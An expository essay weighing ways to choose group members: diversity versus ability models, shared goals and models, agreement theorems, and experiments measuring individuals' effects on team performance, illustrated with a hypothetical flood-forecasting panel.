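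The simulation is also unrealistic in how many of the possible methods a random team covers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports that a random team of ten has all twelve possible steps in nearly half of cases. The probability is about 46%, and another 41% of random teams lack only one step. The random team therefore wins by having almost every method and trying them all. A panel of ten people will rarely have almost every possible approach to a real problem.

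### Problems on which expertise carries over

On a random ring, knowing the value of one point doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours. Holman and colleagues interpret this as a problem that none of the agents understands. Agents that do well there are mostly lucky. In an example from Grim and colleagues, the nine best agents on one ring all used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the nine best on the next two rings used either.

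They also found a correlation of only 0.16 between agents' scores on two random rings, so an agent who scores 1.5 points above average on one ring can be expected to score only about 0.24 points above average on the next. The low correlation didn't hurt the top scorers in Hong and Page's comparison, because the team worked on the same ring used to select its members, but a committee usually tests people on one problem and then gives them another.

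To study real expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother. They gave random values only to points on average x places apart, and joined these with straight lines. An agent can climb a slope on such a ring in small steps, and the same steps tend to work on other rings of the same smoothness. The correlation between scores on two rings rises to 0.89 when x = 1 and to 0.98 when x = 4.

Once x is above 4, teams of the best agents beat random teams, but only slightly. At x = 6, they reach 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for random teams. This shows that Hong and Page's result doesn't hold for all problems, but it is not a strong case for choosing only top scorers.

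Several other changes favour random teams again:

- **More methods.** At x = 8, random teams win once agents can take steps as long as 24. As a rough rule, they win when the longest possible step is at least three times x.
- **Searching at the same time.** Random teams do better if all members search from the same point at once and then move to the best point that anyone found. Hong and Page had reported that this made no difference.
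- **Larger teams.** Random selection works better for large teams, and selection by ability for small ones.

Diverse teams can also do better when expertise is real. When x is between 1 and 3, agents' scores on one ring predict their scores on another very well, but random teams still beat teams of the best agents.

The most useful result for a recruiter may be that mixed teams can do better than teams made up only of top scorers. On the smoother rings (x above 8), Grim and colleagues found that relay teams of nine did best with about seven or eight top scorers and one or two random members. When all members searched at the same time, the best mix was three or four top scorers and five or six random members. A city with several seats to fill could therefore give some to the most able applicants and keep others for people with different methods.

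### Can these models show when diversity wins?

Reijula and Kuorikoski doubt it. They accept that the theorem is valid, but consider it a weak claim about large numbers of agents. A manager cannot use it to decide what to do with a particular team and set of applicants.

In an earlier study, they made the ring reward skill by adding a "stairway", a series of rising values that an agent could climb only with the right steps, such as 5 and 12. Teams of top scorers generally did better when the team was small and the stairway needed few different steps. Random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the stairway needed many different steps. Here too, large random teams caught up because they had nearly all the steps.

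They also tested a model in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and each agent can reverse certain combinations of them. When they randomised the starting point and the order in which agents applied their methods, teams of top scorers and random teams did about equally well. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

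Romaniega shows how easily the theorem itself can fail. Suppose four solutions have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent can turn the third solution into the fourth but can't improve the first two. Another can turn either of the first two into the third but can't improve the third. Each averages 0.625 alone, so they are tied for best. Together they always reach the fourth solution, so no team can do better. Exact ties are rare, but test scores are noisy, so a committee often won't be able to tell several leading candidates apart.

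The theorem also depends on the top scorers being copies that add nothing to one another. Romaniega points out that a hundred copies of a brilliant mathematician could divide up a problem and solve more of it than one could. If copies can help one another, the theorem no longer guarantees that a random team will do better than the top scorers. He also presents a theorem in a similar style, with no copies and with assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity. Neither theorem can show which view is right for a real team, because each conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions about the candidates.

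### A model with two members

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) offers a simpler model in which people can be both able and different. There are, say, 20 skills, some of which are relevant to a given problem. A member's strength in a skill is the probability that she makes progress with it when it is relevant. The team succeeds if any member makes progress, so a problem with more relevant skills is easier.

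In their example, each of the two members has two skills. If both have a strength of 0.5 in the same two skills, they both fail at a given skill with probability 0.25, so the team has a strength of 0.75 in those two skills. If their skills are different, the team has a strength of 0.5 in four skills. The table shows how often four such teams succeed, averaged over all problems of the same difficulty.

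| Members' skills | 1 relevant skill | 10 relevant skills | 20 relevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.5, same skills | 7.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Strength 0.5, different skills | 10.0% | 69% | 94% |
| Strength 0.7, same skills | 9.1% | 71% | 99% |
| Strength 0.4, different skills | 8.0% | 60% | 87% |

On the hardest problems, two members with different skills at strength 0.5 do better than two with the same skills at strength 0.7. The stronger pair does slightly better when ten skills are relevant to the problem, and clearly better when twenty are. The main danger on a hard problem is that nobody has the relevant skill. On an easy problem, almost any team has a relevant skill, so how well the members use it matters more.

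Geller and Misiurewicz caution that they do not know how well this applies to real teams. Their model may also overrate groups of similar people, because it assumes that two members with the same skill succeed or fail independently. Hong and Page's theorem assumes the opposite, that top scorers all fail together. Two hydrologists who trained together are probably somewhere in between.

Diversity matters even more when a team has to prevent every failure. Suppose two security experts each know how to stop ten of twenty kinds of attack, and each succeeds 70% of the time against the kinds they know. Together they stop a random attack 45.5% of the time if they know the same ten kinds, and 70% of the time if their kinds don't overlap. If an attacker tries two different kinds at once, the team stops both 20% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second.

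### What survives of the argument

Hong and Page showed that the best individuals need not make the best team. This was true in their simulation even though the test of ability was perfectly accurate and used the same problem that the team would have to solve. Their result establishes that diversity can beat ability, but field evidence is needed to show how often it does so among real people. Page's remark that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true" is fair only for the theorem under its assumptions.

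The result also does not directly concern demographic diversity, because the agents differ only in their step sizes. Supporters of diversity in the American armed forces still cited it in a brief to the Supreme Court. Hong and Page warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust.

A single test tends to pick similar people. This was true even on smooth rings, where the best agents were real experts. When x = 4, nearly all of them had a step of 1, good for climbing, and a step of 12, good for crossing valleys. If the city scores applicants on how well they would have predicted one past flood, the top scorers may well all have used the same river model. The city could learn more by also showing each applicant the barrier design the panel is stuck on and seeing who can improve it.

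Hong and Page's model leaves out difficulties in communication, such as the trouble the archivist might have explaining her improvements to the hydrologists. They suggest that firms may want people who see a problem in similar ways but search for solutions differently. A panel following that advice would look for some agreement among its members as well as diversity.

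## Choosing people who share goals and basic assumptions

The second hydrologist who applied to the flood panel shares its members' goals and their river model. The panel will have to make hundreds of small decisions, such as which gauges to trust and which villages to warn first, and she would make most of them the way her colleagues would. On the agreement view, this matters more than a somewhat better forecasting record.

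### Founders and their models

In *Field-Building and Deep Models*, a dialogue about hiring in organisations that work on risks from advanced AI, Ben Pace argues for choosing people who share goals and basic assumptions. The dialogue's two speakers, Ben and Albert, are composites of Pace's own thoughts and points other people raised.

Ben thinks the members of a team must share "deep models", meaning detailed accounts of how their problem works. His main example is start-ups. Y Combinator, which invests in them, teaches that the first 10 to 20 hires determine whether a company succeeds or fails. Founders who have understood something new may be ten or more steps of reasoning away from everyone else. They base thousands of decisions on that understanding, so Ben concludes that co-founders must share "at least 90%" of it.

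Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a decision depends on ten assumptions, and two founders have a 90% chance of sharing each one, independently of the others. They will share all ten only about 35% of the time. If the chance is 50%, they will share all ten in about one decision in a thousand, so they will have to argue about nearly every decision.

Albert answers that the field already has more than 20 people and so resembles a large company, where similar views matter less. Ben replies that the newness of the work matters rather than the size of the group, since a restaurant is small and can hire people with all sorts of views. Albert then asks whether an office manager or a web designer has to share the organisation's beliefs about human extinction. Ben thinks they may have to. An operations manager, for example, has to decide whether a workshop should spend its money on food, travel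 or comfortable workspaces, and the right answer depends on what the workshop is for. But this example shows only that the manager must understand the organisation's aims, which is possible without sharing its beliefs, just as a good designer can understand what a client wants without sharing the client's beliefs.

Albert also argues that outstanding outsiders, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, can work out many of the key ideas for themselves if they have money and support. Ben partly agrees, and his final remark weakens the case for hiring like-minded people. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had told him that, even more than people to work on existing research plans, they wanted people who thoroughly understand many of the models and still disagree.

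A group that took this advice would test whether candidates understand its model, rather than whether they believe it. It could ask each candidate to explain the model well enough to satisfy its supporters, and then to say where it is most likely to fail. People who can do this are useful because a model may contain a mistake even if each of its assumptions is likely to be true. If ten assumptions each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. A team whose members believe all ten probably shares at least one mistake, and its members are not inclined to look for it.

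### Agreement that nobody voices

Some groups agree more than their members realise. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky describes a fundraising appeal he sent to several mailing lists for a young nonprofit. Critics immediately posted their reasons for not donating. Other readers sent money, some with congratulatory notes, but none told the lists. Each donor therefore saw the objections but no sign that anyone else had given. At the synagogue Yudkowsky once attended, members called out their pledges from their seats, which encouraged others to give.

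Yudkowsky argues that a group which tolerates only disagreement is irrational too, because it hears only some of its members' honest thoughts. If four members of the flood panel silently accept a forecast and the fifth attacks it, the chair hears only opposition. He would train people to express agreement as well as dissent.

This argument justifies letting supporters speak, but not admitting only supporters. Yudkowsky also describes the opposite failure, in which doubters keep quiet or leave, and the people who remain agree more strongly and reinforce one another. He calls this "evaporative cooling". Admitting only people who agree has the same effect, even if no one leaves.

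### Why firms hire people who share their beliefs

The economist Eric Van den Steen (2005), in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, assumes that people can disagree about the best course of action even when they want the same outcome. Each person prefers to work with colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect those colleagues to "do the right thing". Beliefs also converge over time as people in a firm learn from the same experiences.

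For example, suppose the panel must use either an old river model or a new one, and only one of them will predict the next flood correctly. The chair is 80% confident in the old model, but a colleague will make the choice. The table gives the chair's estimates of how likely the colleague is to choose correctly and how much a conclusive test of the two models would improve that chance. It also gives the same figures for an outsider who considers the two models equally likely to be right.

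| | Colleague favours the old model | Colleague favours the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct choice, according to the chair | 80% | 20% |
| Improvement the chair expects from a test | 20 points | 80 points |
| Chance of a correct choice, according to the outsider | 50% | 50% |
| Improvement the outsider expects from a test | 50 points | 50 points |

The chair will delegate the choice to a colleague who shares her belief, but will want to supervise one who doesn't. She will also be much more willing to pay for a test when her colleague disagrees with her, because she expects the result to change his mind. If he already agrees with her, she may decide that the test isn't worth the money.

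Van den Steen's results in *Culture Clash*, a later paper on mergers, follow this pattern. Shared beliefs lead to more delegation, effort and communication, faster coordination, and less monitoring and internal lobbying. They also lead to less experimentation and information gathering. Other economists reached a similar conclusion about advisers. In their model, a decision-maker does best with an adviser whose opinion differs at least somewhat from her own, partly because the adviser then has to find evidence to persuade her.

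Van den Steen finds that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in sharing beliefs. The table suggests why. The chair would give up a lot to have a colleague who shares her belief, although the outsider thinks a colleague who doesn't share it is just as likely to be right. Sharing a belief does save on supervision and coordination, but the chair's confidence leads her to overestimate the benefit.

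The theory also predicts that managers will be especially selective about early hires, as Y Combinator advises. But founders would feel this need for like-minded colleagues whether or not their own beliefs were true, so feeling it strongly is poor evidence that they should act on it.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

A well-known theorem seems to give agreement a special place among rational people. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who each assign a probability to the same event. The theorem has these conditions:

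- **Common prior.** The two people would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information, and they revise them correctly when they learn something new.
- **Common knowledge of opinions.** Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

If both conditions hold, the two people's probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence is quite different. In practice, the theorem also requires honesty. Aumann says that two people's opinions become common knowledge if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

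The proof starts with all the situations that are possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. If the first person would assign the event a probability of 30% in every one of these situations, then its probability across all of them is 30%. If the second person would always assign 50%, then its probability across the same situations is 50%. But the two people have the same prior, so they can't assign the event two different probabilities across the same set of situations.

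Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people start by thinking that every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

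Agreement can take more than one exchange. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which two people announce probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, then announce the same numbers again after hearing each other. This could happen on the flood panel. Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios for the coming winter, and the levee fails in scenarios 3 and 4. The hydrologist knows from her data that the true scenario is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. The archivist knows from his registers that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2. Both know that her data always narrow the scenarios down to 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and that his registers always narrow them down to 1–4, 5–8 or 9.

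Neither learns anything useful from the first announcement. But if the true scenario were 4, the archivist's answer would have told the hydrologist that the levee was certain to fail, and she would have changed her estimate. When she says 1/3 again, the archivist can rule out scenario 4, so he moves to 1/3 as well.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recounts that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges end in agreement after a finite number of rounds if the number of possible states is finite. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether this could still take impractically long. He found that, however much each of them knows, two people can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they can come within 10 percentage points 90% of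 the time after on the order of a thousand messages.

In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If the theorem's conditions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. In an ordinary conversation, Bob would move much less, perhaps to 10% or 15% to be polite.

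### Agreement before and after the exchange

None of this supports admitting only people who already agree. Two people with a common prior will often disagree until they have compared their evidence, and their disagreement is a sign that they have different evidence to share. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. A group that admits only people with the same opinion will miss many opinions that could have changed its members' minds.

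A group that chooses members who agree can also mislead itself. Suppose a founder tosses a coin of unknown bias four times, sees three heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. He then interviews other people who have each tossed the same coin four times, and admits the first four who also say 2/3. Together the five members have seen 15 heads in 20 tosses, so they put the probability of heads at 73%. But the coin could easily be fair. A fair coin gives three heads in four tosses a quarter of the time, so the founder would need to interview only about sixteen people to find his four. The members are honest and share a prior, but their estimate is wrong because they didn't account for how he chose them.

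The theorem does give some support to shared models, which are the closest thing to a common prior in a real group. Aaronson points out that people with a common prior would agree on how to interpret ambiguous statements and how to weigh each piece of evidence. People who share a model can therefore settle many disagreements by exchanging facts. But if the model is bad, they can fully agree on a bad forecast.

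Aumann noted that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this might count against the assumption of common priors, but the disagreement could also arise because each suspects the other of systematic biases. A recruiter can't tell from a disagreement alone whether two people have different evidence, different priors or too little trust in each other.

### "Value-alignment" among effective altruists

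Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Its organisations have often said they want "value-aligned" people. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer criticised this preference in an essay based on her five years' experience of the movement.

Cremer accepts that like-minded people work together efficiently, and that a group would get little done if it had to keep debating the worth of the scientific method. But she argues that because the movement is trying to find out what is good and how to achieve it, it is bound to make mistakes and needs members who will notice them. A group can defend assumptions it has examined, but if all its members share an assumption they have never examined, or don't even recognise as one, nobody is likely to raise the alternatives.

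She also could not find a clear public definition of "value-alignment". People used the phrase to mean supporting the movement, sharing its worldview or working on the problems it considered most important. *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, part of a series that proposes reforms to the movement, argues that the phrase usually means commitment to a particular set of views, not just to the goal of doing the most good. If so, recruiters who think they are selecting for shared goals are also selecting for shared conclusions.

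Cremer's best numerical evidence comes from surveys of ethical views. In 2019, 81% of the effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, compared with 23% of philosophers in the survey she uses for comparison. She suggests that effective altruists might be more accurate than philosophers, or that something else, such as selection, shared reading or groupthink, might have made their views similar. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Consequentialists may also find a movement devoted to doing the most good especially attractive, even if nobody screens members for their ethical views.

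She worries most about how this similarity reproduces itself. Leaders tend to fund and hire people who think as they do. In a culture that prizes intelligence, someone who questions a leader's decision also risks seeming not to understand it. Small criticisms are welcome because they show that a member can think critically, but objecting to a central belief can make the member look unsuitable. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) describes how this could continue even when members have private doubts. In its model, shared beliefs give rise to social norms, and people may enforce norms that conflict with their own beliefs.

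Cremer acknowledges that her evidence consists only of personal impressions and a few surveys, and that a more varied group can become dysfunctional. One reader who shared her concern about hero worship thought her examples of it were just normal politeness. Her essay describes a plausible danger but does not establish how often it arises or how much variety would be best.

### The people who stayed

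Philip Trammell has described how a group can become unanimous without anyone suppressing dissent. People who hear an unusual claim decide whether the first arguments for it are good enough to justify looking further. Those who aren't convinced leave, and those who stay hear the next round of arguments. After several rounds, nearly everyone who knows the arguments well believes the claim, because the others left before learning them.

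Trammell assumes that each person judges an argument's strength correctly, apart from some random error. The people who stay are therefore more likely to have overrated the argument, much as the top scorers on a noisy test are more likely to have been lucky.

Suppose 100 people hear an argument and 20 stay, all of whom agree with it. Suppose also that each listener decides independently, with a 30% chance of being persuaded if the argument is sound and a 15% chance if it is unsound. A visitor who meets only the 20 might count them as 20 separate judgements in the argument's favour. On that count, each judgement would double the odds that the argument is sound, and all 20 together would multiply the odds by about a million.

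But everyone who disagreed had left, so the remaining 20 would all agree whether the argument was sound or not. Their unanimity adds no evidence beyond the fact that 20 of the 100 stayed. That outcome is about 5 times as likely if the argument is unsound as if it is sound, because the 80 failures to persuade outweigh the 20 successes. If 30 people had stayed, the group would have been just as unanimous, but that outcome would have been about 1,300 times as likely if the argument were sound as if it were unsound.

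The effect is harder to notice when an argument has many steps. Suppose there are five steps, and each persuades 72.5% of the people who hear it. If the rest leave each time, about 73 of the original 100 listeners remain after the first step, then 53, 38, 28 and finally 20. Members can honestly tell each critic that most people who heard the step she rejected found it convincing, as did everyone still in the group, even though 80 of the original 100 listeners rejected one of the steps.

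There are good replies to this argument. The calculation assumes that everyone who left was unpersuaded. If 60 of the 80 left to catch a train before they had formed a view, then the argument persuaded 20 of the 40 people who judged it, which is strong evidence in its favour. A group should therefore find out why people left. (The exact odds are too extreme in any case, because real listeners share backgrounds and don't judge independently.)

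The people who left are also a selected group. All of them rejected the argument, and most never heard the later steps, which may have answered their objections. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell a small group that has understood something difficult from one that is mistaken because of how its members were selected.

Replying to a similar challenge in the comments on *Field-Building and Deep Models*, Pace argued that people can have good reasons to trust a model they can't fully explain to others, but that it is fair to ask them for examples and predictions. Predictions are a particularly good test because whether they come true doesn't depend on who stayed to listen. A group could also pay a few qualified people, chosen before anyone knows their opinion, to study the whole argument. Their verdict wouldn't be affected by the selection Trammell describes.

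### Goals, models and conclusions

Shared goals are the best-justified condition of entry. A reply to the post *ea is insufficiently value neutral in practice* points out that pursuing a bad end effectively is worse than pursuing it badly. A very able forecaster who secretly wants to protect land prices could do the flood panel more harm than a poor one, and colleagues who can't trust her numbers will not get the benefits of exchange that Aumann's theorem describes. The panel should still define its goal narrowly, because members who all want to prevent drownings can have quite different moral theories about why drownings are bad.

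Shared models are worth more when members have to act quickly without consulting one another than when they have plenty of time to talk. But a new organisation relies most on a shared model when it has tested that model least, which is a difficulty for Pace's argument. Customers will soon correct a start-up that has misjudged its market, and investors can spread their money over many start-ups with different ideas. A team that studies rare floods, however, may wait decades to discover a mistake in its model. Such a team should require every member to understand its main model, but should also want some members who doubt it.

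Agreement on conclusions is a poor reason to admit anyone. If a panel selects people who already think a levee will hold, it learns nothing from their votes on the question. Even when people must act together, as in an evacuation, they only need to carry out the plan, not consider it the best one. The exception is a conclusion the panel has already checked thoroughly. If it has tested a rule about river flow against thirty floods, a candidate who rejects the rule without a good reason is probably a weak hydrologist. But the panel should ask a candidate why she rejects its untested forecast for the levee.

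## Choosing people by what they add to a group

In an April 2009 essay on selecting groups, Yudkowsky argued that an institution's performance depends more directly on its groups than on its individuals. He concluded that institutions should put people into groups, score the groups, and look for people who tend to belong to groups that do well. This approach would favor an engineer whose main qualification for a flood panel is that her last three committees improved after she joined.

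### Hens in shared cages

Yudkowsky took the idea from poultry breeding. In the account he relied on, farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs were also breeding from bullies, which succeeded by pecking their cagemates. Their descendants pecked one another to death unless the farmer clipped their beaks or caged them singly. Breeding from the best groups instead raised average survival from 160 to 348 days and egg mass per bird from 5.3 to 13.3 kg.

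The original research, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996), reports slightly different figures, with rises from 169 to 348 days and from 5.1 to 13.4 kg. Starting in 1982, Muir kept each family of hens with the same father in a shared cage and selected or rejected the whole family. The annual death rate in shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

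The hens produced more eggs mainly because they lived longer. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, while the share of days on which hens laid rose from 52% to 68%. If they had lived for 348 days and kept laying at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, and that rise from 91 to 181 is roughly 60% of the total increase. Group selection seems to have worked largely by removing families whose members harmed one another.

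Yudkowsky compared the aggressive hens to the staff of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron evaluated its employees every year, fired the bottom 10% and gave the top performers huge raises and bonuses. Under this kind of rule, an employee near the bottom can save his job by doing better or by making a colleague do worse. This is a good reason to worry about ranking individuals. But Enron's collapse is weak evidence that ranking ruins companies, because Enron also committed accounting fraud.

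The analogy between hens and people fails in several ways. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, say the hens were selected on how their relatives performed as a group. Hens that shared a cage were relatives, so a family's success was good evidence about how its descendants would live together. A recruiter who takes one person from a successful committee puts her among strangers, and the committee may have succeeded because of somebody else. Muir also compared his selected hens with unselected ones, so his results don't show how much better group selection is than choosing the best individual layers. Finally, docility in hens does a farmer no harm, but docile forecasters may not correct one another's mistakes.

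Yudkowsky also described a game called Paranoid Debating for practising group judgement. Four players try to estimate a quantity, such as how many Rhode Islands would fit into Alaska. Each secretly draws a card. The player with the red card tries to mislead the group, while the player with the spade reveals it and chooses the final answer. The answer is a range that should have a 60% chance of containing the true value, and a narrow range that contains it scores best. The deceiver receives the negative of the group's score.

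For real institutions, Yudkowsky preferred a version without a deceiver, in which groups compete for the best score. But a poor estimator who plays with three excellent ones will get an excellent score. Her results begin to reflect her own contribution only after she has played in many different groups.

### Random rotation

The engineer's record is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Committees often look for new members after a bad year, and regression to the mean makes the next year likely to be better whoever joins. She may also have chosen committees that were already improving. Even if each committee had only a 50% chance of improving without her, all three would have improved one time in eight, so a city with many applicants should expect to find a record like hers by luck.

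Random assignment prevents people from choosing promising groups, and repeated assignment separates a person's effect from the effects of particular colleagues. Weidmann and Deming used both in *Team Players* (2021). They first tested people alone on three tasks: memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing; and completing patterns of shapes. Participants then visited a laboratory twice, each time working in two randomly chosen groups of three. Each group had one stronger, one middling and one weaker member, so that the groups had similar levels of skill. The final sample had 255 people in 343 groups.

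The researchers predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores on the same kind of task. For each person, they then averaged the difference between actual and predicted scores over all the groups that person had joined. They called people whose groups consistently beat the prediction "team players". A grandmaster who joins a chess team need not be a team player by this definition, even though the team will win more games, because her individual skill already predicts the improvement.

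A person one standard deviation better on this measure raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. When the researchers reshuffled people among groups in a simulation, fewer than 3% of the reshuffles produced an effect that large.

They also looked for traits that predicted a person's effect on groups. One was social perceptiveness, which they measured with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Test takers see photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is feeling. The table shows how IQ and eyes test scores each correlate with a person's measured effect, with and without the adjustment for task skill.

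| Test | Adjusted for task skill | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Only the eyes test predicted who was a team player; sex, age, education, ethnicity and the three personality traits in the study did not. But a city filling a seat should care more about the unadjusted figures, because it gets the newcomer's own skill as well as her effect on colleagues. On those figures, IQ is a slightly better predictor than the eyes test, so this experiment gives no reason to stop testing ability.

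The evidence that the effect carries over to new tasks is weaker. Weidmann and Deming had 85 of the groups solve a code-breaking problem, a task not used to identify the team players. In their planned analysis, groups with better team players did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.185). Groups with at least one very good team player did significantly better (p = 0.041), but this was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

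Team players may help their groups by getting their colleagues to try harder. Groups with a very good team player rushed through the shapes task 5% of the time, compared with 13% for other groups. In the memory task, most groups divided the material so that each person memorised a different part. People remembered more when their teammates scored higher on the eyes test, even though those teammates hadn't seen the same material and so couldn't supply the answers.

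### People who want to be in charge

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that measured the effect of managers. The researchers recruited 555 people and assigned each manager at random to four different teams of three. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised team performance by 0.22 standard deviations, after accounting for the skills of everyone on the team. Good managers watched for bottlenecks, matched people to tasks and kept them motivated. They made about half as many monitoring errors as other managers.

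Half the groups got a randomly chosen manager, and the other half got the person who most wanted the job. The groups led by people who wanted the job did 0.1 standard deviations worse, and those managers also overestimated their social skills compared with their results on the eyes test. The difference in performance is modest, but it is a good reason for a panel not to make somebody its chair just because she volunteers.

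The traits that predicted success also differed from those in the earlier experiment. Among the randomly chosen managers, fluid intelligence and economic decision-making skill (the ability to direct scarce attention where it is most useful) consistently predicted success. Social perceptiveness was not a strong predictor. There may therefore be no single trait that makes somebody good for groups, and the engineer could be a valuable colleague but a poor chair.

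Weidmann and colleagues also checked their results outside the laboratory. Among 73 participants whose careers they could follow on LinkedIn, the average number of promotions was 0.25 a year, and a manager who was one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more. In a South American grocery chain, store managers with better decision-making skill also performed better. The chain did not move its managers between stores at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment, but it suggests that the laboratory task measures something useful.

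### How many rounds it takes

Four groups are too few to judge an individual. Weidmann and Deming warn that each person's score is noisy, and they draw their main conclusion from the spread of effects across the whole sample. Suppose that a good member raises her group's score by 3 points, and that scores otherwise vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 10. After n rounds, the average score of her groups has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 10/√n. Her effect is as large as two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when:

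3 = 2 × 10/√n

This gives n = (20/3)², or about 44 rounds. With that many rounds, she would still fall below the threshold about half the time through bad luck, and she would need about 90 rounds for an 80% chance of passing it. The calculation assumes that the city already knows how well groups do without her.

The city does not need this much certainty to choose between applicants, since one of them will get the seat anyway. Suppose applicants' true effects on a group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the city picks whichever of four applicants had the highest-scoring groups. The table shows how much more this person would add, on average, than someone picked at random.

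| Rounds per applicant | Standard error | Reliability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 0.08 | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points | 0.26 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 0.47 | 2.1 points |
| 44 | 1.5 points | 0.80 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 0.90 | 2.9 points |

With perfect knowledge, the city would gain 3.1 points. Four rounds achieve about half of that gain and ten rounds about two thirds, while the next 34 rounds add less than a point. A short trial is therefore worth running, even though it can't prove that anyone is a good team player.

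Rotation detects serious harm much faster. If somebody lowers her groups' scores by 10 points, the effect reaches two standard errors after four rounds. The panel could therefore use a short trial mainly to avoid people who make their colleagues perform much worse, as Muir's selection did with his hens.

Trials still take time. If the panel forecast river levels once a month, 44 rounds would take almost four years, whereas weekly forecasts would take ten months. NBER's *Leadership Skills*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that testing leaders with many random groups can be complex and expensive. (When forecasters never meet and only submit numbers, it is much cheaper to calculate what each one adds to the average.)

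*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested a cheaper method, in which people led teams of AI agents instead of humans. According to *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (Orrell and Colard, 2025), the study had 249 participants and used a hidden profile, a decision problem whose best answer a team can find only if members share facts that each holds alone. Leaders' scores with AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their measured effect on human teams. An organisation could give this test without assembling human teams. The test would identify people who draw out information well when they lead, but they might be less useful as ordinary members.

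### The collective intelligence factor

Researchers have also studied whether groups differ in general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley (2010) looked for a similar pattern among groups. The study randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five, which worked on puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations.

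Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. Woolley and her co-authors used factor analysis, a method for finding underlying scores that account for the correlations among many tests. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, within the 30% to 50% range typical of individual intelligence tests. The researchers called this factor the collective intelligence factor, or c.

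The tasks need only moderate correlations to produce that percentage. If each of k tasks has a correlation of r with every other, the first factor accounts for this share of the variation:

[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

With five tasks and r = 0.29, the share is 43%. With five unrelated tasks it would still be 20%, and usually higher in a small sample. So some groups tend to be better across these tasks, but a group's result on one task is only a rough guide to its result on another.

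The early results suggested that c had little to do with members' own intelligence. In the first study, c correlated at 0.52 with how well groups later played checkers against a computer, compared with 0.18 for members' mean IQ. Groups had higher c when their members scored better on the eyes test, shared speaking turns more equally and included more women.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, c. How a group worked together predicted c best, followed by its members' individual skill. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve an existing group, but it calls for some caution, since a group may also work together well because the task is going well.

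The paper also found that the proportion of women predicted c through the group's average social perceptiveness. If that explanation is right, recruiters should test candidates' social perceptiveness rather than use sex as a substitute. Men and women were equally good team players in Weidmann and Deming's experiment, which supports this advice.

### Doubts about c

Researchers outside Woolley's circle have had much less success finding c. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Attempts to reproduce c all succeeded in the 12 samples from Woolley and her collaborators, but all failed partly or completely in the seven from independent researchers.

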